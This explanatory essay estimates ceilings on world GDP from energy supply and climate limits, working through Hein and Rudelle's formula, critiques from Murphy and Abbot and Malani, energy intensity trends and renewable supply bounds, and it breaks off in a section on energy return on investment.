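# Physical ceilings on the size of the world economy: estimating limits from climate damage and energy supply, and exploring them with scenarios

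## What a ceiling on world GDP is and how the estimate is set up

A ceiling on world GDP is the largest yearly output the world economy could reach under a given set of assumptions about how much energy people can obtain and how much extra heat they and their economy can bear. It differs from most economic forecasts, which cover how fast output will rise over the next few years or decades. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, calculated such a ceiling with a short formula, and their results range from 1.3 to about 7,000 times the world economy of 2017. Nearly all of the formula's terms involve a judgment about physics, land use or economics that someone could reasonably make differently.

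### What GDP measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the money value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a year. Final goods and services are those that the end user buys. *Gross Domestic Product*, Callen's explainer for the International Monetary Fund, uses bread as an example. Flour is an intermediate input and the loaf is the final product, so counting both at full price would count the flour twice. GDP also excludes unpaid work, such as a baker making a loaf for the family.

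World GDP is the sum of every country's GDP, converted to a common currency. It was about $118 trillion in 2025, according to *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), a page in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That figure is in 2025 prices. To remove the effect of inflation when comparing years, statisticians value each year's output at the prices of one base year. The result is called real GDP, and the ceiling is a multiple of it.

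GDP is a sum of money values, not a physical quantity. The geophysicist Dorian Abbot and the legal scholar Anup Malani illustrate this in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) with an imaginary country, Simplexia, which has a fixed amount of land and produces only housing and entertainment. Its GDP is square meters of housing times their price, plus hours of entertainment times their price. This total can grow without more land. Builders can put up several stories where there used to be one, and television can bring a play on one stage to far more people. Citizens can also change what they buy. If a plot of land yields entertainment worth more than the housing it yields, switching it from housing to entertainment raises GDP.

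Real GDP is also hard to measure. According to the World Bank's data notes, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), statisticians often estimate the output of services from wages or the number of employees because they have no good direct measure. If they miss an improvement in quality, they understate growth. Prices from an old base year also become a worse guide as the economy changes. These problems are manageable over a decade, but over several centuries, "a thousand times the GDP of 2017" means valuing things that do not yet exist at past prices, so only the order of magnitude is very meaningful.

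### How a physical limit could bind a sum of money

Hein and Rudelle assume that every economic activity needs energy, so a maximum for energy use implies a maximum for GDP. Abbot and Malani write the relation as an identity in which the world's rate of energy use equals population times income per person times energy used per dollar of income. Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year, income per person by 1.73%, and output per unit of energy by 1.2%, so energy use grew by 2.07% a year. If energy use had stopped growing and efficiency had kept improving at the same pace, the world economy could still have grown by 1.2% a year.

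So a cap on energy caps GDP only if the energy used per dollar of GDP cannot keep falling forever. The physicist Thomas Murphy has argued that it cannot, first in the Do the Math blog post *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) and later in a journal comment, *Limits to economic growth*. In the comment, he grants that money is not subject to the laws of physics and that counseling or trade in fine art can grow with little extra energy. Suppose that half the economy depends on physical resources when those resources stop growing, and that GDP still grows tenfold each century. The physical half would shrink to 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would then be almost free relative to incomes. Murphy finds this absurd because everyone needs these things and their supply is limited. Their price should therefore settle at some level above zero, which would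 limit how far the rest of the economy could outgrow them.

This argument is more about prices than physics, and Murphy concedes in the 2011 post that it is less direct than the case against endless growth in energy use. The post also gives no figure for where growth would stop. In one illustration, Murphy lets non-physical activities reach 75% of the economy, but calls that share arbitrary. Abbot and Malani are more optimistic. In their growth models, the economy reaches a heat limit within a few hundred years under some plausible settings and never does under others. Hein and Rudelle accept that their ceiling does not hold if the world decouples GDP from energy use, which in its absolute form means that GDP grows while energy use stays flat or falls.

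### Primary energy, terawatt-hours and watts

The formula uses primary energy, which is energy as people take it from nature, before conversion losses. A coal plant turns about a third of the coal's energy into electricity and loses the rest as heat, and a lamp loses more when it turns that electricity into light. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the share of the world's energy supply wasted as heat at two-thirds.

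Solar panels and wind turbines burn no fuel, so statisticians have to choose how to count the electricity they produce. Ritchie and Rosado (2026) describe two conventions in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*. One counts 100 terawatt-hours of solar electricity as 100, while the other counts it as about 250, the fuel that a fossil plant would have needed to produce the same electricity. The physical supply is the same either way, but the choice affects comparisons between a future supply of mostly solar power and a past supply of mostly coal, oil and gas. An estimate of the ceiling has to make this comparison.

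A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy equal to a billion kilowatt-hours, while a watt is a rate, measuring energy per second. Hein and Rudelle take world primary energy in 2017 to be 162,000 TWh. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, this is an average of about 18.5 trillion watts (terawatts, TW). According to the Energy Institute, supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, or roughly 167,000 TWh and 19 TW. Accounting rules changed between the two estimates, so the difference between them is a poor guide to growth. TWh are convenient for describing supply, but rates are better for questions of heat because the Earth's temperature depends on the balance between incoming and outgoing power.

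### Greenhouse warming and waste heat

Energy use warms the planet in two ways. Burning fuel releases greenhouse gases such as carbon dioxide, which slow the escape of heat to space long after the fuel has burned. Nearly all the energy that people use also becomes heat itself, called waste heat, including the part that did useful work. For example, a car's fuel heats the engine and moves the car, and the motion then turns into heat in the brakes, the tires and the air.

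Waste heat currently has a tiny effect compared with greenhouse gases. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) puts the world's energy use, averaged over the Earth's surface, at about 0.04 watts per square meter, against 2.7 for the greenhouse gases that people have added. Hein and Rudelle estimate that waste heat warmed the planet by 0.012°C in 2017. But switching to clean energy ends only the greenhouse part of the warming. A fusion reactor emits no carbon dioxide, but every unit of energy it delivers still heats the planet.

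Coal, uranium and fusion fuel release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, whereas sunlight warms the Earth whether or not a solar panel captures it first. Hein and Rudelle therefore count no waste heat for solar, wind, water and biomass. Balbi and Lingam add that a dark panel absorbs some light that the ground would have reflected back to space, so solar power on a huge scale would cause some warming. Solar power from satellites adds heat to the Earth, as fusion does, because it beams down energy that would have missed the planet.

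### From Budyko's remark to an estimate

The idea that heat from human energy use could itself become a problem goes back at least to the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who raised it in a 1969 paper on ice ages, *The effect of solar radiation variations on the climate of the Earth*. He calculated that a drop in sunlight of only 1.6% could make the ice sheets advance unstoppably to the equator. Near the end of the paper, he considered whether people might prevent this and observed that "all the energy used by man is transformed into heat". If energy use kept growing at the rate of the time, that heat would be comparable with the energy from the sun in less than two hundred years, and the ice would melt instead of spreading.

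Three years later, in *The Influence of Man on the Climate*, Budyko (1972) projected that energy production would grow 6% a year and warned that the world could reach a "heat barrier" within about a century. Budyko also noted that wide use of solar energy could avoid this barrier. Such early dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Today's waste heat is about ten thousand times smaller than the heat from the sun. It would match the sun's heat in about 160 years if it grew 6% a year, and in about 400 years at the 2.3% that Murphy uses.

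Budyko wrote about ice and energy, and Murphy wrote a 2011 post about whether growth can last, but neither estimated the largest possible size of the economy. Hein and Rudelle knew of no earlier publication that had estimated how big the economy could get under energy constraints and when it would reach that size.

### The formula

Hein and Rudelle start from a curve through world data for 1960 to 2015, on which GDP rises as primary energy to the power 1.48. The Energy Institute's figures for the past 75 years fit this curve well enough. Energy demand grew six-fold and the world economy 14-fold, and six to the power 1.48 is about 14. Hein and Rudelle then estimate the most energy the world could use in a year, which they split into two parts.

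One part is energy from the sun's current output, where the limit is whatever panels, turbines, dams and crops can collect. The other part is energy that adds heat. To bound it, Hein and Rudelle express the yearly waste heat as a share of the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year, and multiply that share by a constant, C, to get the warming. Turning the calculation around gives the energy that a permitted amount of warming allows. The permitted amount is the warming headroom: the temperature rise at which the economy stops growing, minus the rise that greenhouse gases have already caused. Adding the two parts, dividing by the energy use of 2017 and applying the curve gives

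GDP ceiling = 0.928 × [ R/E₀ + (H/C) × (S/E₀) ]^1.48

| Term | What it stands for | Value | Judgment it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Renewable limit, per year | 200,000 to 1 million TWh | How much land people will give over to energy |
| E₀ | Primary energy in 2017 | 162,000 TWh | How to count energy that involves no fuel |
| H | Warming headroom | 7 K minus 2 to 5 K of greenhouse warming | How hot is too hot for growth, and how far the world will cut emissions |
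| C | Warming per unit of waste heat, as a share of sunlight | 114 K | How strongly the climate responds |
| S | Sunlight reaching the Earth in a year | About 1.5 billion TWh | Almost none |
| 1.48 | Energy-GDP exponent | From the fitted curve | Whether a pattern from six decades will hold for centuries |

The factor 0.928 comes from fitting a smooth curve to scattered data and has no physical meaning. As a result, the formula puts the economy at 93% of its actual size when energy use is at its 2017 level. This 7% error is noticeable in a ceiling of 1.3 but doesn't matter in one of several thousand.

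Either energy supply or heat can set the ceiling. If no new energy source arrives, the world faces a supply limit, because it runs out of energy to collect long before waste heat becomes a concern. Hein and Rudelle handle this case by dropping the second term in the brackets, since the headroom can't be used without a new source. If fusion or power from space becomes practical on a large scale, energy is plentiful and the world faces a heat limit, because using more energy would make the planet too hot.

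The two cases give very different ceilings. Each kelvin of headroom allows about 13 million TWh of energy use a year, which is about 80 times the world's use in 2017 and 13 times the highest estimate for renewables. Entering that one kelvin alone into the formula gives an economy about 620 times the size of 2017's. The results therefore span more than three orders of magnitude, and whether a new energy source exists affects them more than any other input.

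The world becomes "too hot" at the damage limit, the warming at which harm to people and production stops the economy from growing. Hein and Rudelle set it at 7 K above pre-industrial temperatures. They describe it in one place as the point beyond which the world economy would collapse and in another as the point where growth ends, which they say comes well before any threat to human existence. These could be quite different temperatures. The formula also treats damage as all or nothing. An economy at 6.9 K produces as much from each unit of energy as one with no warming, but at 7 K growth ends. Greenhouse gases alone can cause all the warming the limit allows. If the true limit were 5 K and emissions had already caused 5 K of warming, even unlimited fusion power could not raise the ceiling above what renewables can support.

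## Converting an energy limit into a limit on GDP

To turn a limit on energy into a limit on GDP, Hein and Rudelle extrapolate their fitted curve several centuries ahead. To get the curve, they took world GDP in constant 2010 dollars and world primary energy for each year from 1960 to 2015, divided each series by its 1960 value, and used curve-fitting software to find the best power law:

GDP relative to 1960 = 0.915 × (energy relative to 1960)^1.48

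The curve accounts for 99% of the variation in GDP (R-squared = 0.99). Using 2017 as the base year changes the constant to 0.928 but not the exponent.

### Why the curve fits so well

Almost any two quantities that grow steadily will produce a close fit, so an R-squared of 0.99 is not strong evidence that energy use and GDP affect each other. Suppose GDP grows 3% a year and energy use 2%, roughly the global rates that Murphy gives. After any number of years, GDP will have grown by almost exactly energy's growth factor to the power 1.5, which is the ratio of the two growth rates. This would be true even if neither affected the other.

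In data that Abbot and Malani collected on 18 commodities, copper use grew 2.88% a year between 1960 and 2018, and GDP per ton of copper grew 1.29% a year. A power law relating GDP to copper use would therefore have an exponent of about 1.45, nearly the same as for energy. Few people would conclude that the copper supply limits the size of the world economy, since aluminum or optical fiber can often replace copper. Treating energy differently requires a reason beyond the fitted curve. Hein and Rudelle's reason is that every economic activity requires some energy. That is a good reason to think that an economy with no energy would produce nothing, but it doesn't imply an exponent of 1.48 or any other particular value.

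Another difficulty is the direction of cause and effect. Hein and Rudelle cite a meta-analysis by Bruns, Gross and Stern (2014), which concluded that GDP growth causes energy use. This is plausible, since richer people buy bigger homes and more flights. But the ceiling depends on what happens to GDP when the energy supply stops growing, and we can learn little about that from how people spent extra income when energy was plentiful.

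The data also can't separate two explanations for why a unit of energy now yields more GDP than it did in 1960, because energy use and knowledge both grew throughout the period. Efficiency might rise with the scale of energy use, or it might rise with time as engineers learn. On the fitted curve, GDP per unit of energy stops rising as soon as energy use does. If efficiency instead improves with time, by 1.2% a year as in Abbot and Malani's data, the economy keeps growing at that rate under a cap on energy, and there is no ceiling until the improvements run out.

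### What the exponent implies

Hein and Rudelle write that their model does not allow for decoupling, because GDP on the curve can rise only if energy use rises. They are right about absolute decoupling, but any exponent above 1 builds in relative decoupling, since 1% more energy comes with more than 1% more GDP. At their highest ceiling, GDP is 7,003 times its 2017 level but energy use is only about 420 times its 2017 level, so each unit of energy yields about 17 times as much GDP as in 2017.

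With an exponent of 1, meaning GDP per unit of energy doesn't grow, the same energy supports an economy only about 390 times the size of 2017's. Other exponents are also defensible. Abbot and Malani's growth rates for 1965 to 2020, which have GDP per unit of energy growing 1.2% a year, imply 1.58. In their commodity data it grew 1.89% a year, which implies 1.91. They don't explain the difference, but it may come from using another GDP series.

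The table applies these exponents to the four levels of energy use behind Hein and Rudelle's results, keeping the constant at 0.928.

| Exponent | Ceiling at 1.2 times 2017 energy | At 6.2 times | At 165 times | At 417 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 154 | 387 |
| 1.48 (Hein and Rudelle) | 1.3 | 14 | 1,784 | 7,003 |
| 1.58 | 1.3 | 16 | 3,000 | 12,800 |
| 1.91 | 1.4 | 30 | 16,000 | 95,000 |

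The exponent hardly matters if energy use can grow by only a fifth, but if it can grow 417-fold, using 1.91 instead of 1 raises the GDP ceiling by a factor of nearly 250. The high ceilings also require the longest extrapolation, since energy use has grown only about six-fold in the past 75 years.

If GDP per unit of energy kept growing at its recent pace, it would rise 17-fold in about 200 years. The International Energy Agency's *State of Energy Policy 2026* reports that the world's energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP, has fallen by about 30% since 2000. Each unit of energy therefore yields about 43% more GDP than it did then. It is unclear whether this pace can last for 200 years.

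### How much more GDP a unit of energy could yield

GDP per unit of energy can rise because people convert energy more efficiently, or because they get more economic value from each unit of useful heat, light or motion. Physics limits conversion efficiency, and motors and lighting are already fairly close to the limit. Murphy notes that electric motors are 80–90% efficient. LEDs are about ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs, but they can improve only threefold before reaching the theoretical maximum for white light. If lighting kept improving tenfold per century, it would reach that maximum before 2100. Murphy expects much less than a tenfold gain in most uses of energy.

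On some measures there is more room than this. Engineers use the word exergy for the part of energy that can do work, such as turning a wheel. The ocean holds a lot of heat but very little exergy, while electricity is almost all exergy. Furse (2025), in *Are there biophysical limits to technical change?*, describes an oil furnace that turns 85% of its fuel's energy into heat. Despite this high efficiency, the furnace wastes much of the oil's exergy, because it burns the oil at about 2,000°C just to warm a room. A plant that first used the hot flame to generate electricity, and then heated the building with the leftover heat, would get far more out of the same oil.

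Furse also follows the exergy in coal through a power plant to a light bulb. Of every 27 units in the coal, 8 reach the customer as electricity and 2 come out as light, an efficiency of about 7%. If the whole world economy converted energy this inefficiently, perfect conversion would raise useful output about 14-fold. That is still less than the factor of 17, and no real process is perfect. Eliminating the two-thirds of energy that the world now wastes as heat would give only a threefold gain. Each unit of useful energy would then have to yield nearly six times as much GDP to reach 17.

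The evidence that this can happen is mixed. Furse reviews studies of "useful work", the exergy left after all conversion losses, and finds that it tracks GDP more closely than fuel use does. Across 101 countries, useful work per worker is closely correlated with GDP per worker (R-squared above 0.9 on logarithmic scales), and no country combines high productivity with little useful work. In the United States, the ratio of useful work to GDP changed little over a century, although it has fallen since the 1970s. The six countries with the most GDP per unit of useful work in 2019 were Hong Kong, Ireland, Singapore, Panama, Mauritius and Switzerland. Furse calls all of them tax havens and suspects that much of their apparent success reflects financial accounting.

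This suspicion is fair, but the correlation across countries has the same weakness as the curve across years. Rich countries use more of nearly everything, and Furse acknowledges that the correlation does not establish the direction of causation. The fall in the American ratio since the 1970s also suggests that getting more value from useful energy is at least possible.

Efficiency gains in individual machines don't always raise the national average either. As countries get richer, they do more heating, cooling and personal transport, which tend to use exergy less efficiently than industry does. This offsets some of the improvement in their machines. Furse attributes China's lead over the United States in average exergy efficiency to its larger share of industry, since China's individual processes remain less efficient. Policy could counter this shift, for example by reducing the need for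 heating and car travel, but it can't remove the thermodynamic limit.

### Whether necessities can become almost free

Murphy argues that food, energy and materials cannot become almost free relative to incomes while everyone needs them, because one person could then afford to buy them all and raise the price. This would also limit how much value people can add to a fixed supply of energy, so economic growth should stop well within a century of the end of physical growth.

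How much growth this leaves depends on how small a share of the economy physical goods can become. Suppose they make up half the economy when energy and materials stop growing. If their share can't fall below 25%, as in Murphy's illustration, the economy can only double. With a minimum of 5%, it can grow tenfold, and with 0.5%, a hundredfold.

Agriculture and energy already make up very small shares of the economy. Kümmel (2024), in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*, puts agriculture at 0.6% of US GDP in 2009 (farming is only part of what people pay for food) and energy at about 5% of production costs in industrial countries. Nobody has cornered the food supply, even though it is cheap relative to the whole economy. However, food became cheap while farmers were producing more of it, so this example doesn't show what happens when supply stops growing. Kümmel also points out that famines drastically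 raise the price of food, and with it agriculture's share of GDP, which is the effect Murphy has in mind.

The size of the fixed supply also matters. If world energy use stopped growing today, many people would still want more heating, cooling and transport, and would bid for them as their incomes rose. At 420 times today's energy use, with a population of similar size, basic needs would use a tiny part of the supply, though demand for luxury uses might still make energy expensive. Murphy's argument is therefore most convincing when the ceiling on energy use is low.

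A bigger problem is that growth can continue while a price stays high. Suppose necessities in fixed supply always take 25% of spending, while the output of everything else grows 2.3% a year. Statisticians can calculate real GDP growth by weighting the growth of each kind of output by its share of spending. By this method, GDP grows about 1.7% a year indefinitely, even though necessities become more expensive in step with incomes.

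For growth to die out, the share of spending that goes to necessities has to keep rising toward 100%. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution between necessities and everything else, which measures how readily people replace one with the other as relative prices change. If the elasticity is below 1, extra entertainment and counseling lose value so quickly that necessities absorb more and more spending, and growth fades. If it is 1 or higher, growth continues. Murphy doesn't estimate the elasticity, so the price argument gives a condition for a ceiling but doesn't show that the condition holds.

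Abbot and Malani raise a different objection to Murphy: that he makes a category error by applying physical limits on efficiency to a sum of money values. A new pill that prevents dementia, for example, could add enormous value while using almost no extra energy. The pill is a good counterexample to the claim that GDP can't outgrow efficiency, but it is less effective against the price argument, which doesn't treat GDP as physical. The gain from a pill also happens only once, so endless growth would need an endless series of such gains.

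In 1974, the economist Robert Solow identified what the two sides disagree about. In a passage that Kümmel quotes, he wrote that if output per unit of resources has an upper limit not far above its current level, "then catastrophe is unavoidable". Some theoretical work supports a limit. In *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*, Herbert, Giraud and colleagues (2023) model the economy as an engine that turns concentrated energy and matter into useful work and waste, and that wastes more when it runs faster. They find that yearly output must have an upper limit even if technology keeps improving. Krysiak, whose formal framework they build on, wrote that limits probably exist for most physical goods but did not quantify them, and none of these sources gives an exponent.

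### Abbot and Malani's growth model

Abbot and Malani first use their identity, which links energy use to population, income and efficiency, to estimate the effect of slower population growth. If population were constant and the other historical rates stayed the same, energy use would grow 0.53% a year instead of 2.07%. If population shrank by 0.53% a year, incomes could keep growing at their historical rate with no growth in energy use.

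These sums are true by definition, and they don't explain why efficiency improves or whether it will continue to. Abbot and Malani therefore turn to a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in which output depends on technology and on each input raised to a fixed power:

output = technology × capital^0.538 × energy^0.020 × labor^0.442

The exponents are estimates based on the growth of output and inputs in 66 countries between 1965 and 2019. The exponent on energy is 0.0199, which means 1% more energy raises output by about 0.02%. Technology here covers everything that raises output without more inputs, including knowledge and better organization. It grew about 1% a year.

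Its future growth depends on two opposing forces. More workers produce more ideas, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues found values from 0.9 to 7.2 in different parts of the economy, with a median of 2.5. Abbot and Malani calculate how long it would take for waste heat to bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, a far higher limit than the 7 K that Hein and Rudelle use.

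| β | Time until the heat limit |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never |
| 1 | More than 1,000 years |
| 1.045 (close to past technology growth) | About 300 years |
| 1.1 | Under 200 years |
| 2.5 | Under 100 years |

This pattern looks backwards. Slower innovation ought to mean a smaller economy, less energy use and less heat. The explanation is that Abbot and Malani hold the growth of output fixed at its historical rate, along with the growth of capital and the workforce. Energy has to make up whatever is missing:

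growth in energy = (growth in output − 0.538 × growth in capital − 0.442 × growth in labor − growth in technology) ÷ 0.0199

Dividing by 0.0199 means multiplying by about 50, so if technology grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly, energy use has to grow 5 percentage points a year faster to compensate. This is why small changes in β make such a difference. At the median β of 2.5, energy use has to rise about ten-thousandfold in less than a century, or by more than 9% a year, to maintain output growth. A real economy would grow more slowly instead.

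The dates are therefore poor forecasts, and Abbot and Malani warn against reading them as specific predictions. They are better treated as the result of asking how much energy it would take to maintain past growth if innovation faltered. The results support the paper's main claim, that nobody can confidently put the heat limit a few centuries away by extending past trends. They support optimism about growth much less, because the model can't show growth slowing.

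### How much output depends on energy

The exponent of 0.02 on energy matters more for the ceiling than any of these dates. In Abbot and Malani's production function, halving energy use with capital and labor unchanged would reduce GDP by only 1.4%. Holding energy use constant, instead of letting it grow 2.07% a year, would slow economic growth by 0.04 percentage points. On Hein and Rudelle's curve, halving energy use would reduce GDP by 64%, and holding it constant would end economic growth.

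Neither result realistically describes what a cap on energy would do. The 1.48 is too high because Hein and Rudelle leave out capital, labor and technology, which grew alongside energy and also raised GDP. The 0.02 is probably too low. Furse gives a similar example from the economist Edward Denison, whose reasoning in 1979 implied that losing half of all energy would reduce output by 2.5%. Furse considers this implication so absurd that it discredits the approach.

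Kümmel attributes the low estimates to economists' common assumption that an input's effect on output equals its share of total costs. This is true if firms can choose any mix of inputs. But a machine can use only as much energy as its design allows, and firms can automate only as far as current technology permits. These limits keep firms from replacing expensive labor with cheap energy as much as they would like, so energy's effect on output can be much larger than its 5% cost share. Kümmel's statistical estimates of this effect are far above that share.

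This argument applies only partly to Abbot and Malani, who estimated their 2% from growth data rather than from costs. But Kümmel's higher estimates also rest on weak evidence. Furse, who shares Kümmel's view that energy is essential, argues that production functions will fit almost any inputs that have trended together, so the fits in this literature are no more conclusive than Hein and Rudelle's R-squared of 0.99.

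Abbot and Malani also argue that economies can shift between resources. Relative to energy, the world's use of land has fallen 1.83% a year since 1960, while its use of aluminum has risen 2.25% a year. This is good evidence that producers can replace one material with another, but weaker evidence that they can replace energy. Aluminum and nitrogen fertilizer, two of the fastest-growing commodities in the data, both take a lot of energy to make, so fertilizer saves land partly by using more energy.

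### Recent trends in energy intensity

If the world were approaching absolute decoupling, energy intensity would be falling as fast as GDP grows. It fell 1.2% a year between 1990 and 2010 and 2.2% a year between 2010 and 2015, according to ESMAP's *Energy Efficiency*, a chapter in a report tracking the United Nations energy goals. The decline has been slower since 2019, averaging about 1.3% a year, with 1% in 2024 and an estimated 1.8% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global progress on energy efficiency picks up in 2025* (2025). The IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) estimates larger declines in 2025 for China (more than 3%) and India (more than 4%).

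On Hein and Rudelle's curve, a world economy growing 3% a year uses about 2% more energy each year, so intensity falls by about 1%. Intensity has fallen slightly faster than this on average since 2019. With the same 3% growth, intensity declines of 1.3% and 1.8% would correspond to exponents of roughly 1.8 and 2.5. A single year is too short a period to extrapolate from, but the exponent is clearly not fixed. Data for 2026 may be especially hard to interpret because of the Hormuz crisis, described as the "largest energy shock in history" in the headline of Evans (2026), *IEA*.

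Some of the improvement comes from how statisticians count energy. If they count solar power as the electricity it produces, replacing a coal plant with solar panels reduces primary energy by more than half, even if customers use as much electricity as before. The switch does save fuel, but a country can make it only once.

World energy use is still growing, so absolute decoupling has not happened globally. *Global Energy Review 2026 Key findings* (Dodds, 2026) relays an IEA finding that energy demand grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, while electricity use grew much faster than total demand. The studies Furse reviews also find relative decoupling but nothing close to absolute decoupling. Individual countries can appear more decoupled than the world as a whole because they import energy-intensive goods. Murphy cites a study that found much of Switzerland's decoupling came from moving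 industry abroad.

The rebound effect may be one reason efficiency has not reduced total energy use. More efficient cars make driving cheaper, for example, so people drive more. Fuel savings also leave them money to spend on other things that use energy. Furse and Murphy both cite research suggesting that rebound cancels much of the energy saving.

Rebound makes energy use less likely to level off by itself. Once supply or heat caps energy use, however, better efficiency can't raise the total, so gains that now go partly into higher energy use would all go into producing more GDP from the same amount of energy. The world economy has never operated under such a cap, so there is no direct evidence of how long efficiency gains would continue.

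## Bounding the energy supply: renewables and new carbon-neutral sources

Hein and Rudelle estimate that renewables could supply at most 200,000 to 1 million TWh a year. The lower figure is only about a quarter more than the world used in 2017, and both are far smaller than the supply of sunlight. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight carries 1,365 watts per square meter. A sphere has four times the area of the disc of light it intercepts, so the average over the Earth's surface is 341 watts per square meter, or about 1.5 billion TWh a year in total. The planet reflects about 30% of this back to space, and the rest is roughly 6,600 times the energy that people used in 2017.

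The limit on renewables therefore depends on how much of this sunlight people could collect, and at what cost in land, equipment and money.

### From sunlight to electricity

Researchers usually narrow the supply in stages. De La Beaumelle, Blok and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Technical, Economic, and Feasible Potential of Renewable Electricity*, distinguish five kinds of potential:

- **Theoretical:** all the energy in the resource, such as all the sunlight that reaches the surface.
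- **Geographical:** the part that falls on suitable land, which may leave out cities and nature reserves.
- **Technical:** the electricity that current or soon-to-be-available equipment could produce there.
- **Economic:** the part of the technical potential that could compete on price.
- **Feasible:** the part that people might really build, given public acceptance, policy and environmental harm.

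*Global available solar energy with physical constraints* (Dupont, Koppelaar and Jeanmart, 2019) illustrates the first three stages. It divides the world into cells of about 100 square kilometers and excludes forests, cities, water, protected areas and steep slopes. It then allows solar plants on 10% of grassland, desert, cropland and shrubland, and on 5% of land with mixed vegetation. This leaves 5.4 million square kilometers for photovoltaic panels, which convert light directly into electricity.

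At a solar plant near Seville, Spain, the ground receives an average of 207 watts of sunlight per square meter, counting day and night. The best panels in the analysis turn 18.6% of this into electricity after all losses, giving about 38 watts per square meter of panel. But the rows must be spaced apart, so the panels cover only about a fifth of the site, and the plant averages 7.7 watts per square meter of land.

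### Where the two bounds come from

Hein and Rudelle took their bounds from a 2015 study by Deng and colleagues, who estimated how much land each technology could use, at a resolution of about a kilometer. According to a review by de La Beaumelle and colleagues, Deng's team aimed for a "realistic" technical potential that allows for acceptance, cost, remoteness and competing land uses. No other global study in the review did this for several technologies.

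Most of the supply is solar. Dupont and colleagues list Deng's ranges in exajoules, which convert to 88,000–782,000 TWh for photovoltaic plants, 58,000 TWh for rooftops and 36,000–299,000 TWh for concentrated solar power. Concentrated solar plants use mirrors to focus sunlight and heat a fluid that drives a turbine. The upper figures add up to 1.14 million TWh, more than Hein and Rudelle's bound for all renewables, probably because photovoltaic and concentrated solar plants would compete for some of the same land.

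The fivefold gap between the bounds mostly reflects a judgment about how much land could be used to produce energy. If all the energy came from plants like the one near Seville, 200,000 TWh would take about 3 million square kilometers, nearly the area of India. A million TWh would take 15 million square kilometers, which is about 10% of the world's land and half the area of Africa.

Whether people would accept this depends partly on what else they could do with the land. Dupont and colleagues think solar plants are hard to combine with other uses, apart from a few such as sheep grazing. Other researchers cited by de La Beaumelle and colleagues expect farming and panels to share fields, which would raise the limit. Conservation could lower the limit, and Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) warn in *A global assessment of the risks to biodiversity and Indigenous people’s lands* that badly planned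 solar and wind farms can threaten wildlife and traditional land uses.

### How other estimates compare

De La Beaumelle and colleagues collected estimates of technical potential published mostly between 1998 and 2021. The table converts their results to TWh a year.

| Technology | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photovoltaic plants | 101,000 | 465,000 | 13,600,000 |
| Rooftop solar | 6,000 | 15,800 | 69,000 |
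| Concentrated solar power | 4,200 | 1,600,000 | 10,400,000 |
| Onshore wind | 19,300 | 152,000 | 717,000 |
| Offshore wind | 4,200 | 193,000 | 626,000 |
| Hydropower | 3,100 | 13,900 | 26,400 |
| Geothermal electricity | 300 | 12,500 | 1,590,000 |
| Ocean thermal energy | 24,900 | 83,300 | 123,000 |

The highest figures, including those for waves, tides and salinity, add up to about 27 million TWh, 27 times Hein and Rudelle's upper bound. With this total, their formula gives an economy about 1,800 times the size of 2017's, as large as their lower ceiling with unlimited fusion power. But the total counts some land twice, because the review doesn't account for competition between technologies. At the Seville plant's output per square kilometer, the photovoltaic figure alone would require about 200 million square kilometers, more than all the land on Earth. That figure could be right only if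 panels stood much closer together or produced much more.

Estimates nearer to a million TWh also need a lot of land. *Solar and wind energy potential under land resource constrained conditions* identifies 33.6 million square kilometers in the G20 countries, an area larger than Africa, as suitable for solar energy, with a potential of 923,000 TWh a year. The land may well be physically suitable, but nobody has shown that people would be willing to cover all of it with solar panels.

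Researchers still haven't settled on a narrower range. Heinrichs, Weinand and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale resource assessments for solar photovoltaics*, reviewed studies covering whole countries or very large regions. They found that researchers often documented their assumptions poorly, seldom validated their results and left out the cost of coping with variable output. Few had tried to estimate feasible potential, which is needed to estimate a ceiling on GDP.

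### Why wind has a tighter limit

The atmosphere turns less than 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs into wind. *Physical limits of wind energy within the atmosphere* (Kleidon, 2020) explains this by treating the atmosphere as a heat engine. The tropics absorb more sunlight than higher latitudes, and the temperature difference drives winds that carry heat toward the poles. Carrying more heat generates more power only up to a point, because it also reduces the temperature difference. The maximum is about 1.7 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. Estimates from observations are higher, at 2.1 to 2.5 watts per square meter.

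Turbines can capture only part of this power because they slow the wind. A single turbine draws on fast air from all around it, but deep inside a huge wind farm, energy arrives only as quickly as the air above supplies it. Kleidon calculates that, on a large scale, turbines could extract at most 26% of the wind's energy, or about 0.5 watts per square meter. This is less than a tenth of what the solar plant near Seville produces from the same area.

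If every square kilometer of land yielded this average, the total would be about 650,000 TWh a year. The highest estimate for onshore wind in the table is higher, even though researchers normally exclude cities and protected areas. Many estimates multiply the output of one turbine by the number that would fit, without allowing for how turbines slow the wind across a region.

Nishino (2013), in *Limits to the power density of very large wind farms*, reached a compatible result from the drag of the wind on the ground. For a given drag, the maximum power a very large farm can extract rises in proportion to wind speed, while a lone turbine's power rises with the cube of wind speed. Calculations based on single turbines therefore exaggerate the benefit of windy sites for very large farms.

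### Subtracting the energy that panels and turbines cost

Making panels, mirrors and turbines takes energy. The energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a plant produces over its life divided by the energy needed to build, run and dismantle it. A plant with an EROI of 8 uses one-eighth of its output for these purposes and leaves seven-eighths for the rest of the economy.

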